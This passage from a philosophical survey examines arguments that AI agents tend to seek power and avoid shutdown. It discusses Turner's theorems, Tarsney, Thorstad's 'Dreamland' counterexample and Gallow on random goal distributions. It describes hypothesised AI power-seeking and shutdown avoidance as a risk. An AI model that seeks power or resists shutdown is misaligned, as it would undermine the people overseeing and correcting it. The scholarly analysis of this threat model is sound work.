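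Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, because it may care at least a little about their people. But this reply works only if the agent has some such concern, and a randomly chosen goal may not include any. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. He thinks it would be most useful to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. Nobody can calculate that without saying more about what the agent is likely to want.

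### Nobody draws goals at random

People train artificial agents for particular purposes, so there is no reason to expect their goals to resemble a random sample. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. But they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

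Thorstad argues that rearranging an agent's values tells us almost nothing about how it will behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these acts, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he commits a crime, but hardly changes the chance that someone with his upbringing would have such values.

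He also shows how easily we can change what "most" goals favour. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. This would give us a simple way to make real agents safe if they did go, but it seems more likely that an agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and another, and so would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent would do, and the original argument that agents avoid shutdown also relies on counting states.

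Gallow accepts random desires only for the sake of argument, and says it is fair to suspect that an agent trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. He asks critics of his distribution over desires which one we should use instead. This is a good reply to someone who agrees with Bostrom that we can predict what an agent will pursue without knowing its goals, since that person also needs a distribution. But it doesn't answer Thorstad, who denies that we should make predictions this way.

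Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to think real agents' goals are anything like random, and that such agents might dislike power or share our values. He still thinks a default tendency matters, because it may be hard to know before we deploy an agent whether training has removed it. Under complete ignorance, he adds, an agent is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Allowing for such attitudes would rule out absolute convergence, but perhaps not strict convergence.

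Real goals could also favour resources *more* often than random ones do. Developers have more reason to build a superintelligent machine for long and difficult projects, such as curing diseases or proving theorems, than for simple tasks like buying gum, and extra resources are more likely to help with difficult projects. Suppose, as before, that moderate resources are enough for a and b but only extreme resources make c possible. Having extreme rather than moderate resources then promotes a third of random goals. But if developers train nine agents in ten to pursue c, having extreme resources promotes the goals of at least 90% of the agents that exist.
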